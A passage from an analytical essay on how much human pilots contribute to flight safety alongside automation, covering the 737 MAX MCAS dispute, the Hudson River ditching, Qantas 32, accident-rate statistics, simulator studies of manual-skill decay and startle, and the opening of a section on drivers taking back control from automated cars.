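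The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. EAIB pointed to electrical and flight-control faults that began 18 days after delivery, and argued that a bird strike could not explain them. The cause affects how much blame falls on the aircraft's manufacture, but it matters less for judging MCAS, which should have withstood a failed sensor whatever the reason.

John Lauber, a former NTSB member, argued in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the Ethiopian report had missed safety lessons by not exploring why the crew "failed to take meaningful action". His criticism is fair about the engine power and the order of the trim steps, since other crews could learn from both. But his phrase does not describe the flight well, because the crew quickly identified and used the switches, then spent two and a half minutes trying to fly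 an aircraft that was badly out of trim.

"Unrecoverable" seems accurate for the final dive but is too strong for the flight as a whole. Lower power or more electric trim at the start would probably have given the pilots a better chance, and leaving the switches off would have prevented the last activation.

Designers need to know what share of ordinary crews would respond as the safety assessment assumes. The NTSB found that none of the three crews did. If 63% of crews responded as Boeing assumed, there would be only about a 5% chance that three in a row would not, so the true share was probably lower. This estimate is rough, because two of the flights involved the same faulty aircraft and investigators might never have heard about an activation that a crew handled promptly. Even so, 63% is far below the near-certainty that the "major" rating required.

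The legal consequences fell mainly on the manufacturer. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to defer prosecution. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request. The only individual charged was Boeing's former chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA over MAX training and manuals. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

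## Emergencies that crews handled, and how common they are

The evening before Lion Air's 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, another crew coped with the same fault. Few people outside the airline would have heard about that flight if the crash had not followed. Investigators write their longest reports about crashes, so those reports mostly describe pilots who failed. Judging the value of human operators also requires knowing how crews save aircraft and how many failures they handle that nobody investigates.

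### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Each engine took in at least two birds weighing about 8 pounds each, one of them into its core. The standard test for an engine core used a 2½-pound bird. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust at about 2,800 feet, and the aircraft came down on the Hudson River three minutes and 32 seconds later. Everyone survived, but five people were seriously injured. The times below come from the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

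| Seconds after the birds struck | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Captain switches on the engine ignition and starts the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that drives a generator |
| 12 | Captain takes over flying from the first officer |
| 17 | Captain calls for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 | Captain reports that they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 39 | First officer starts the checklist |
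| 54 | Controller offers a runway at LaGuardia, and captain answers that they may end up in the Hudson |
| 95 | Captain asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 120 | Captain tells the passengers to brace |
| 130 | Controller offers a runway at Teterboro, and captain says they can't reach it |
| 153 | First officer reports that the engines have not restarted, and captain calls for the flaps |
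| 212 | Aircraft touches down on the river at 125 knots |

The captain of flight 1549 announced that he was taking control, unlike the pilot on flight 447 who took the controls back without saying so. Flight 1549's first officer was then free to read the checklist. He had 15,643 flying hours but only 37 on the A320, and he had qualified on it two weeks earlier. His recent training helped, because he remembered that this was one of six failures for which pilots should go straight to the printed handbook, and he found the page at once. The copilot of Lion Air 610 took longer to start reading a checklist than flight 1549 spent in the air after the bird strike.

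The checklist was a poor fit for the emergency. Airbus had written it for a failure above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time. It ran to three pages, and the crew got no further than the ninth step of the first part, while the advice on ditching was in the third part. One step called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike.

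The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds, about a sixth of the time available, trying to restart engines that no pilot could have restarted. Fuel was still burning in both engines, and the damage was mechanical, but no cockpit display could show this. NTSB investigators thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose such damage under that pressure. They wanted engines that could indicate whether thrust was recoverable. The US Navy and NASA had both started work on this but had run out of money for it.

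Starting the auxiliary power unit was the eleventh step on the checklist, but the captain did it before the crew got that far. Each engine's generator needs the engine core to turn at about 54% of full speed. When the first officer switched off the left engine to try a restart, its core slowed from 83% to 39% in ten seconds, and the right engine's core was already below 15%. By then the auxiliary unit was available to supply electricity.

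The flight computers stayed in normal law, with the envelope protection that flight 447's crew had lost. The protection was active from 150 feet down to the water, so the captain could demand as much lift as possible with little risk of a stall. In the last two seconds he held his stick fully back, and the aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the 17.5 degrees that the computers allowed. However, the computers also softened his nose-up commands below 100 feet, which may have reduced the final levelling-out.

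The ground proximity system was less helpful. It gave 15 alerts in the last minute and a half, warning of terrain that the pilots were deliberately approaching. These alerts override a separate spoken warning that the aircraft is getting too slow. The crew never heard that warning, and the captain had trouble holding the speed he wanted. An older ditching checklist included a step to switch off the terrain alerts, but Airbus dropped that step when it merged the checklist with another in 2005.

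### Whether the crew could have reached a runway

Investigators had pilots recreate the emergency in Airbus simulators in Toulouse. Of 20 attempts to reach a runway, 15 produced usable data, and in eight of those the pilot turned towards an airport immediately and landed safely. The pilots knew what was coming, so they needed no time to recognise the failure or decide what to do. When the investigators added a 35-second delay to one run to account for that time, the landing failed.

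A single run proves little, but the loss of height supports the same conclusion. The aircraft reached its highest point, 3,060 feet, nineteen seconds after the strike. Forty seconds later it had fallen to 1,650 feet.

The captain later said that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because a crew that fell short would have had nowhere else to land. Many pilots who turned back at once would still have come down in a city. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the people on board their best chance of surviving. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a US study of how pilots work with cockpit automation, lists the captain's decision among cases in which pilots managed an unexpected risk.

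The simulator runs also revealed an assumption much like Boeing's about MCAS. The A320's structural standard for ditching was based on a descent angle of about half a degree at the water, and the FAA had approved it without finding out whether pilots could achieve that angle with no engine thrust. In 11 of the 12 usable runs, pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees, and the damage to its fuselage made the rear slide-rafts unusable. Only an Airbus test pilot met the target, by levelling off at high speed just above the water and letting the aircraft slow until it settled.

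The outcome also depended partly on luck. The aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, including the forward slide-rafts, although the route did not require it, and rescuers were close by. The crew made good decisions, but the same decisions over open sea might have saved fewer people.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore for Sydney. *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013) traces the cause to a badly machined oil pipe, which cracked and leaked. The leak fed a fire, a turbine disc broke up, and the pieces tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring in the wing. The pilots heard two loud bangs and then saw indications that an engine had failed.

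When an engine failed on an Airbus A380 over Indonesia, it damaged the electrical, hydraulic and other systems, leaving the crew with many failures at once. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the crew completed the required actions for all of them before returning to Singapore and landing safely. Flight 1549's pilots could not finish the checklist for one failure, but the A380 still had three engines, so its crew did not have to land immediately.

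Its flight crew was also unusually large. Centre for Aviation's *ATSB* reports five flight crew among the 469 people on board, although only two pilots fly an A380 at a time.

Extra time and extra pilots help a crew in different ways. In an invented example, 40 system failures each need a minute's attention, and the crew must deal with them in order because each action can change what the next should be. One pilot flies while another works through the list, which takes 40 minutes. A crew with three and a half minutes would get through three failures, however many pilots it had. With enough time, extra pilots can do other work alongside the list, such as checking a landing calculation or talking to the cabin crew, and can watch for mistakes by the two who are busy.

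We can't tell from Qantas 32 how much the extra pilots helped, because the crew also had plenty of time. Neither time nor an extra person guarantees a good result. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of time, and flight 447's captain returned to the cockpit only after the aircraft had stalled.

### How rare accidents are

Airlines operated about 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), a summary of figures from the airlines' trade association. That is about one accident per 760,000 flights and one fatal accident per 4.8 million. At those rates, a pilot who made 800 flights a year for 30 years would have about a 1 in 30 chance of being in an accident and a 1 in 200 chance of being in a fatal one, so very few pilots can learn from their own accidents.

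Fatal accidents are now so rare that one year's count means little. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) lists none in 2023 and four in 2024. If the true average were two a year, chance alone would produce a year with none about one time in seven, and a year with four or more about as often. The count also depends on what the compiler includes. The trade association found seven fatal accidents in 2024, three more than Airbus, which counts only certain jets built to carry more than 40 passengers.

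Airbus also compares generations of aircraft. The fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, has electronic flight controls and envelope protection. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, its rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third generation's. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade.

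The comparison covers only loss-of-control accidents. An Air India Boeing 787, which also has electronic flight controls, crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 241 people on board. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* states that there were no loss-of-control accidents that year, so the comparison excludes this crash. For fatal accidents of all kinds, Aerossurance's *Airbus Report* gives an older claim, based on data to 2013, that fourth-generation aircraft had half the rate of third-generation aircraft.

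Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in where they fly, who flies them and when. Suppose that region alone determined safety, with 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights in one region and 1 in another. If older aircraft made half their flights in each region and newer ones made 90% of theirs in the safer one, the rate would be 0.55 for older aircraft and 0.19 for newer ones. The newer aircraft would look 65% safer even though their design had no effect on safety.

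Aviation changed in other ways while airlines were buying these aircraft. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group credits the falling accident rate to envelope protection, but also to more reliable engines, better simulators, teamwork training, improved procedures, collision and terrain warnings, and the sharing of safety data. A US programme begun in 1998 reported that its safety measures, which were not limited to new aircraft, had cut the death rate in American commercial aviation by 83% by 2007.

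Still, the pattern of accidents suggests that envelope protection has helped. The biggest improvement is in the kind of accident it should prevent, whereas Aerossurance reports that runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, had continued almost undiminished up to 2013. If the only difference were that newer aircraft belonged to better airlines, all kinds of accident should have become rarer to about the same degree. The figure of 91% probably still includes some of the other influences. These rates can't show how much of the safety came from the pilots and how much from the machine, because nearly every flight had both.

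### What observers found on ordinary flights

The working group that wrote the 2013 study included researchers and members from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions. They reviewed 26 accidents, 20 serious incidents and 734 reports that pilots and controllers submitted. They interviewed 11 airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. They also used records from trained observers who sat in the cockpit on 9,155 normal flights around the world.

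The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of those flights. A threat is anything that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margins, so most of these malfunctions were far from emergencies. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, and only about one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had programmed it before departure.

If 20% of flights still have a malfunction, airlines had about 7.7 million such flights in 2025. Even if a malfunction had played a part in all 51 accidents, that would be one accident for every 150,000 of these flights. But most of the malfunctions would have done no harm whatever the crew did, so pilots did not prevent 7.7 million accidents.

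The working group also found emergencies in which crews had no suitable procedure. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched and changed speed without warning off Western Australia because its software accepted readings from a sensor already known to be faulty. The aircraft's manuals gave no specific actions for this. In January 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power on final approach to Heathrow, and the pilots kept the aircraft under control so that it hit the ground with its wings level. The group worried that such failures might become more common as aircraft systems grew more interconnected, because manufacturers cannot test every combination.

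The weaknesses it found resemble those in earlier cases. Over 60% of the accidents involved errors in flying by hand, including wrong responses after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected. In more than half, investigators had described the pilots as out of the loop. Pilots selected the wrong mode in 27% and trusted the automation too much in about a quarter. The group chose these accidents because they involved control of the flight path, so the percentages overstate how common such errors are in accidents generally.

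The flight observers also rated how well crews used the automation. Trouble with modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings during climb, descent and landing. Airline procedures required crews to call out and cross-check every mode change, but this did not fully protect them from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion worked out beforehand what the automation would do and discussed it in more detail than the procedures required. Accident reports could hardly have revealed that this helped, because the flights on which it worked had no accident.

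Observers can also find weaknesses that have not yet caused a crash. When an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise poorly placed for landing, the crew is supposed to break off the approach and climb away. Crews did so in only 3% of these approaches, and in 98% of those climbs the aircraft exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Most of the other approaches ended in a normal landing, so pilots have little reason to change their habits and get little practice at the manoeuvre.

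### Why crashes and rescues cannot measure a pilot's value

Pilots' net value is the number of crashes they prevent minus the number they cause in aircraft that would otherwise have landed safely. Crash statistics include the crashes pilots cause and the emergencies they fail to handle, but not the emergencies they handle successfully.

The table shows two invented worlds, each with 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights, which is close to the real figure for 2025.

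| Per million flights | Crews handle 99% of dangerous emergencies | Crews handle 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that would be fatal without the crew | 10 | 0.2 |
| Crashes prevented | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Emergencies that end in a crash | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Crashes caused in sound aircraft | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total crashes on record | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Net crashes prevented | 9.8 | 0 |

In either world, investigators would find that crew errors caused half the crashes and that crews failed to prevent the rest. Removing the pilots in the first world would raise crashes fifty-fold unless a machine could do as well in the emergencies, but investigators might still conclude from their findings that pilots were the main problem. The earlier break-even calculation for automation also requires the missing figures, because a designer cannot compare human and machine failures without knowing how often each succeeds.

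Famous rescues show that crews sometimes save an aircraft, but not how often. Flight 1549 became well known because it was so unusual. A list of rescues also leaves out the small corrections that pilots make to prevent emergencies and may not report.

Malfunctions appeared on 20% of the observed flights, in over half of the serious incidents and in 15% of the accidents. Comparing these figures can give absurd results because the samples were chosen in different ways. The figures for observed flights and accidents, for example, would imply that a malfunction makes an accident about 30% less likely. Cockpit observers noted any malfunction that could complicate the flight, while accident investigators were looking for causes, and the working group had chosen accidents that suited its subject.

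The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recognised that very few sources record what pilots do well, and recommended better ways to collect such data. Recordings from routine flights could supply some of it. Analysts would pick out every flight with a given failure, whatever its outcome, and record what the crew did. They would then run a sample of those failures in a simulator with no crew response, as the BEA did for flight 447. Comparing the simulated outcomes with the actual ones would show roughly what the crews had contributed. Running the same failures with other crews would show whether that contribution was typical.

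Recorders cannot show what a pilot noticed or intended, so analysts would still need interviews and confidential reports. They would also need data from far more flights than observers can attend. Even if ten in every million flights had an emergency that only a crew could handle, a sample of 9,155 flights would have less than a 1 in 10 chance of including one.

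## Simulator tests of pilots' skills

Emergencies that only a crew can handle are rare, so researchers stage them in simulators, where they can give every pilot the same fault, vary the automation, and record what each pilot does. Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automation would lose both their manual control skills and their ability to diagnose faults. Tests on airline pilots suggest that the loss of diagnostic ability is more serious, though how much manual skill pilots lose depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

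### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, making simulated flights in and out of Memphis, an airport new to most of them. A working 747 pilot in the other seat did routine tasks on request but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

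The researchers tested hand-flying by having the pilots follow a programmed route with three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot steered and the autothrottle managed the engines. At the middle level, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director's crossed bars. At the lowest, they flew on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and deciding for themselves how to move the controls and set the thrust. The route included an arrival, an approach to the runway, and a missed approach, in which the crew gives up the landing and climbs away.

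The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale.

| Errors | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
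| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Approach: vertical path to the runway | Not tested | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | Not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Missed approach: speed | Not tested | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly on raw data early in their careers, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes. Even so, the pilots stayed on course almost all the time, and the few who drifted off the path to the runway noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Casner and his colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact.

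That description is fair for the arrival and the approach but generous for the missed approach, where the pilots missed more than a third of their assigned speeds when flying on raw data. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions, apparently by mistake, since its table shows the errors on raw data.) The missed approach is a busy manoeuvre that airline crews seldom fly, and an emergency is likely to be at least as busy.

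On the arrival, the pilots oddly made more speed errors when using the autothrottle and flight director than when using neither. The researchers suspected that pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off. If so, some of these errors came from unfamiliarity with partial automation and had little to do with lost flying skill.

### Losing track of the flight

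In a second set of tests, the pilots flew without the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. They had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, an older method they had all learned but no longer practised.

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 found their way to it. They made more errors later, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and prepare the next step. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the course for the final approach. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the landing, three went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

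For the last set, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. Two of them, a lagging altimeter and a skewed heading indicator, affected only the display of the pilot being tested, who could compare it with others in the cockpit. The third made every airspeed reading wrong, much as ice had on Air France 447.

| Number of pilots out of 16 | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading | False airspeeds |
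|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly all 16 pilots noticed each fault, but noticing it often did not help. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed until they set off the stall warning. Eight of the 16 had the problem under control after no more than two warnings, while the other eight had between four and 13.

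Even so, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, which the pilot flying Air France 447 did not do. Only five added thrust. They faced one fault at a time, without ice, turbulence or a long list of messages, so their response shows that they knew the basic recovery, but not that they would have managed it in the conditions on Air France 447.

Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work" and that the more worrying problems lay there. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern in 1971, in a study that Casner and his colleagues used as their model. The pilots in the 1971 study trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. They kept most of their skill at the controls but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations.

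### Where the pilots' attention went

Designers of cockpit automation hoped it would free pilots to think about the progress of the flight. To test this, an experimenter asked pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task in hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when following the flight director and 7% when flying on raw data.

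Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings in the false-airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they follow what the computer is doing.

This is plausible, but the correlations support it only weakly. With 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Some pilots may also be more attentive than others, which would improve both their concentration and their navigation even if no skill had decayed. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better with the three faults, perhaps because airlines practise the same few faults each time.

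The experiment also had no baseline, because nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they spent years with automation. The results show what they could do on one day, but not how much skill they had lost. They described their early training as thorough, so they had probably lost some.

### Why other tests found weaker hand-flying

Several researchers have reported less reassuring results on manual flying skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. The pilots also rated their own skills more highly than their flying justified, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on pilots' self-reports.

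A presentation at the RETRE Conference (2009) described a test of 66 airline pilots that examined how they moved the controls as well as where the aircraft went. Two pilots can hold the same path while one makes a few smooth corrections and the other makes many quick ones. The researchers separated these styles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into slow and fast components. The method could be used to distinguish a student from an instructor. Using the same kind of analysis, Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that pilots' control movements depended more on how much they had flown in the previous few weeks than on their total experience.

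German researchers reached a similar conclusion about practice. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) recorded 57 Airbus pilots on a 45-minute approach and landing without the usual guidance. In a larger test, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected pilots flew a raw-data approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the path to the runway less accurately than short-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than rank did, and recent practice predicted it better than total hours or the time since flight school.

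Much of the disagreement with Casner comes from differences in scoring. Suppose two pilots are told to hold 150 knots. One stays within 2 knots, and the other swings between 141 and 159. Casner's standard counts an error only when a pilot strays by more than 10 knots, so neither has made one. A study that averages the deviations would find the second pilot much less precise. Casner and his colleagues themselves described their pilots as rusty and compared this with Ebbatson's results.

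The samples differed too. Casner's pilots were volunteers who all flew a large long-haul aircraft, so the sample had no short-haul pilots to show what frequent practice might do. He measured practice by asking pilots whether they did it "at least sometimes", and 11 of the 16 said they flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Comparing those 11 with the other five would have about a one in seven chance of detecting a difference of half the normal variation between pilots. With 126 pilots in two equal groups, the chance would be about 80%. Casner's failure to find an effect of practice is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

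*Flying the Needles* also has a weakness, because airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random. Long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in age, career or the aircraft they fly, and a pilot's fleet is only a rough measure of how much they have flown by hand. But the result is in the same direction as Ebbatson's, which was based on a different measure of practice.

These studies suggest that pilots who practice infrequently fly less precisely by hand, though usually within safe limits on a normal approach. In Casner's tests, pilots made their larger errors when they had to work out where they were or which instrument was wrong. If an airline responded only by having its pilots follow the flight director by hand more often, they would be practicing the skill that had declined least.

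### A before-and-after comparison from medicine

None of these experiments followed the same pilots from before automation to after it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) came closer with a study of doctors, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was built on machine learning, which means engineers trained it on examples instead of programming it rule by rule.

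The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This fall of 6 percentage points is larger than chance would normally produce, and it happened in real work with patients.

But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI, so anything else that changed at the centres could have contributed. Critics pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had risen steeply, which may have left the doctors more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully without one, a habit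 they could perhaps break quickly. It is impossible to tell from the detection rate which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on the answer.

### Emergencies that pilots could not foresee

A pilot who has kept a skill still has to recognise when to use it. In an earlier experiment, Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, gave 18 active 747 pilots emergencies in the form they knew from training. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

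*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists the three emergencies as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and adds that pilots took longer to respond when an event surprised them. These are among the best-known emergencies in flying, and surprise did not change the correct responses. However, the pilots had learned those responses when they effectively knew what was about to happen.

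Pilots who can foresee a drill therefore need little time to notice and understand the problem, so the drill mainly tests whether they can choose a response and carry it out. Such drills are still worth doing, because a pilot who can't carry out the response in a drill is unlikely to manage it in an emergency. But a perfect score is weak evidence of how the same pilot would cope with a problem they didn't expect.

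Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested a way to practise the missing stages. They divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, and put them in a simulator set up as a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them had little experience flying. Both groups spent about 30 minutes practising with a failed engine or rudder.

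The researchers told one group beforehand which fault was coming and how to respond, and repeated each exercise several times before moving on. They told the other group only that something would go wrong, mixed the order of the faults, and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which an engine failed. The second group took longer to identify the faults during practice, which an instructor might easily have taken as a sign of worse training.

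Both groups then faced a test they did not expect. One engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below 80 knots, the controls could not counter a large difference in thrust between the engines, so a pilot who added power to correct a slow approach could roll the aircraft out of control. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the pilots with predictable training lost control in the air. When their speed fell to 80 knots, the pilots with varied training averaged 19% of full throttle on the good engine, compared with 56% for the others.

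With groups this small, the true gap in success rates could be anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points, but even the lower figure would be a large gain from half an hour of practice. The benefit did not carry over to another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator slowly went wrong. Neither group had practised this problem, and both took about two minutes to identify it. Varied practice had taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust but had not made them better at handling surprises in general, so airlines would still need to choose which principles to teach. The test also followed the practice within the same session, so the researchers could not say how long the advantage would last.

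### Fear, and what a simulator leaves out

Surprise comes from an event that does not fit what a person expects, and it can occur without startle. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. In the Delft simulator, 26 pilots each flew eight short flights, with events that included a lightning strike, a false stall warning and heavy cargo that broke loose and pitched the nose up. Throughout, the pilots listened to numbers over a headset and pressed a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one.

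Pilots who said they had been more startled responded more slowly to the numbers, but their ratings of surprise showed no significant link with speed. Surprise could still be harmful, because sorting numbers requires no understanding of the aircraft, which pilots in the other experiments found difficult. But the result suggests that training for surprise may not address the effects of startle. EASA had the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM develop a simple technique for managing startle, and they trained 40 KLM pilots in a session short enough to fit into an airline's regular simulator programme.

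Nobody knows how closely these simulator tests resemble a real emergency. Pilots in a simulator know that they can't die, and they expect something to go wrong. Chen's pilots, for example, faced six abnormal events in about two hours. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, David Woods, who studies people and complex machines at Ohio State University, said that pilots respond faster in simulators, and that a response that takes five to ten seconds there might take twice as long in the air. Designers who rely on simulator times should probably allow for a difference of about that size, particularly since Boeing's three-second assumption for the 737 MAX proved too short by more than half.

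The experiments do not reproduce boredom or fear. Casner's pilots let their minds wander a fifth of the time with the autopilot on, even with someone questioning them every two minutes. A crew in the fifth hour of a night flight has nobody questioning them to keep their attention on the flight. Researchers can use simulator tests to compare two kinds of training or to learn which tasks pilots find hard, but not to estimate how likely a frightened crew is to respond correctly to an unexpected fault it has never seen.

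### What regulators ask for

EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) ranks aircraft upset, in which an aircraft unintentionally enters a dangerous attitude or speed, as the highest-risk area for commercial air transport. It lists degraded manual flying skills among the influences on this risk, along with mode confusion, high workload and unexpected automation behaviour.

Regulators mostly recommend hand-flying practice rather than require it. Leonidov (2025) reports in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that in 2013 EASA advised airlines to include manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training and to encourage it on ordinary flights where conditions allow. In 2017 the FAA recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. Since 2019 regulators have required training in how to prevent and recover from upsets, which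 now covers startle and surprise. But Leonidov finds no specific requirement to practise manual flying more often than at the yearly proficiency check, and no consistent assessment of it separate from managing the automation.

How often pilots should practise is hard to say. Leonidov models skill as falling exponentially,

skill after *t* months = starting skill × e^(−λ*t*)

where λ is the rate of forgetting, and sets 80% of the starting level as the minimum. He takes a loss of 30% in four months for the thinking skills, which makes λ about 0.089 a month, so a pilot would reach the minimum after two and a half months. If the loss were 15%, it would take five and a half. Leonidov credits the 30% to Casner's 2014 experiment, but that paper contains no such figure and could not have produced one, because it did not follow pilots over time. A yearly interval may well be too long, but no measurement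 described here supports a particular alternative.

His accident figures have a similar problem. He counts 41 of 73 loss-of-control cases between 2010 and 2024 as involving poor manual flying, slow recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. More hand-flying might help with the first, but Casner's results suggest that slow recognition needs different practice, such as navigating without the computer or diagnosing unannounced faults.

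Private flying raises the same concerns, usually without a second pilot to help. *Overreliance on Automation*, the US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's outreach topic for November 2025, warned that relying on automation in place of hand-flying skill may have contributed to a significant number of fatal loss-of-control accidents. The committee's topic for November 2026, *Avoiding Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents*, covers accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The outline does not mention automation, but AVweb reports that the committee's briefing of 16 November does.

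According to the briefing, better cockpit displays have reduced these accidents, but about 40 still happen in a typical year, and roughly half of those are fatal. Like Bainbridge, the briefing warns that automation can hide a growing problem. Its examples are ice on the wings, unbalanced fuel and a faulty sensor. The committee advises pilots to learn the limits of their automation, know how to disconnect it quickly, fly by hand regularly and take refresher training.

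Hand-flying practice would address only some of these accidents. The committee studied 41 of them and found 11 in which pilots navigating by sight carried on into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. Better control of the aircraft might have helped some of these pilots once they were in cloud, but they first needed to recognise that they should turn back.

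## Drivers who must take back control

Airline pilots regularly retrain in simulators, but people who buy a car that steers itself usually get no training in taking back control, and they may have only a few seconds to do it.

### Watching the road, or waiting for a signal

Engineers classify automated cars on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to step in at once. United Nations rules treat such driver assistance as Level 2 because it performs only part of the driving. At Level 3 the car also watches the road, and the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a *takeover request*, a signal to resume driving. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without help from its occupants,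 though remote staff may assist it.

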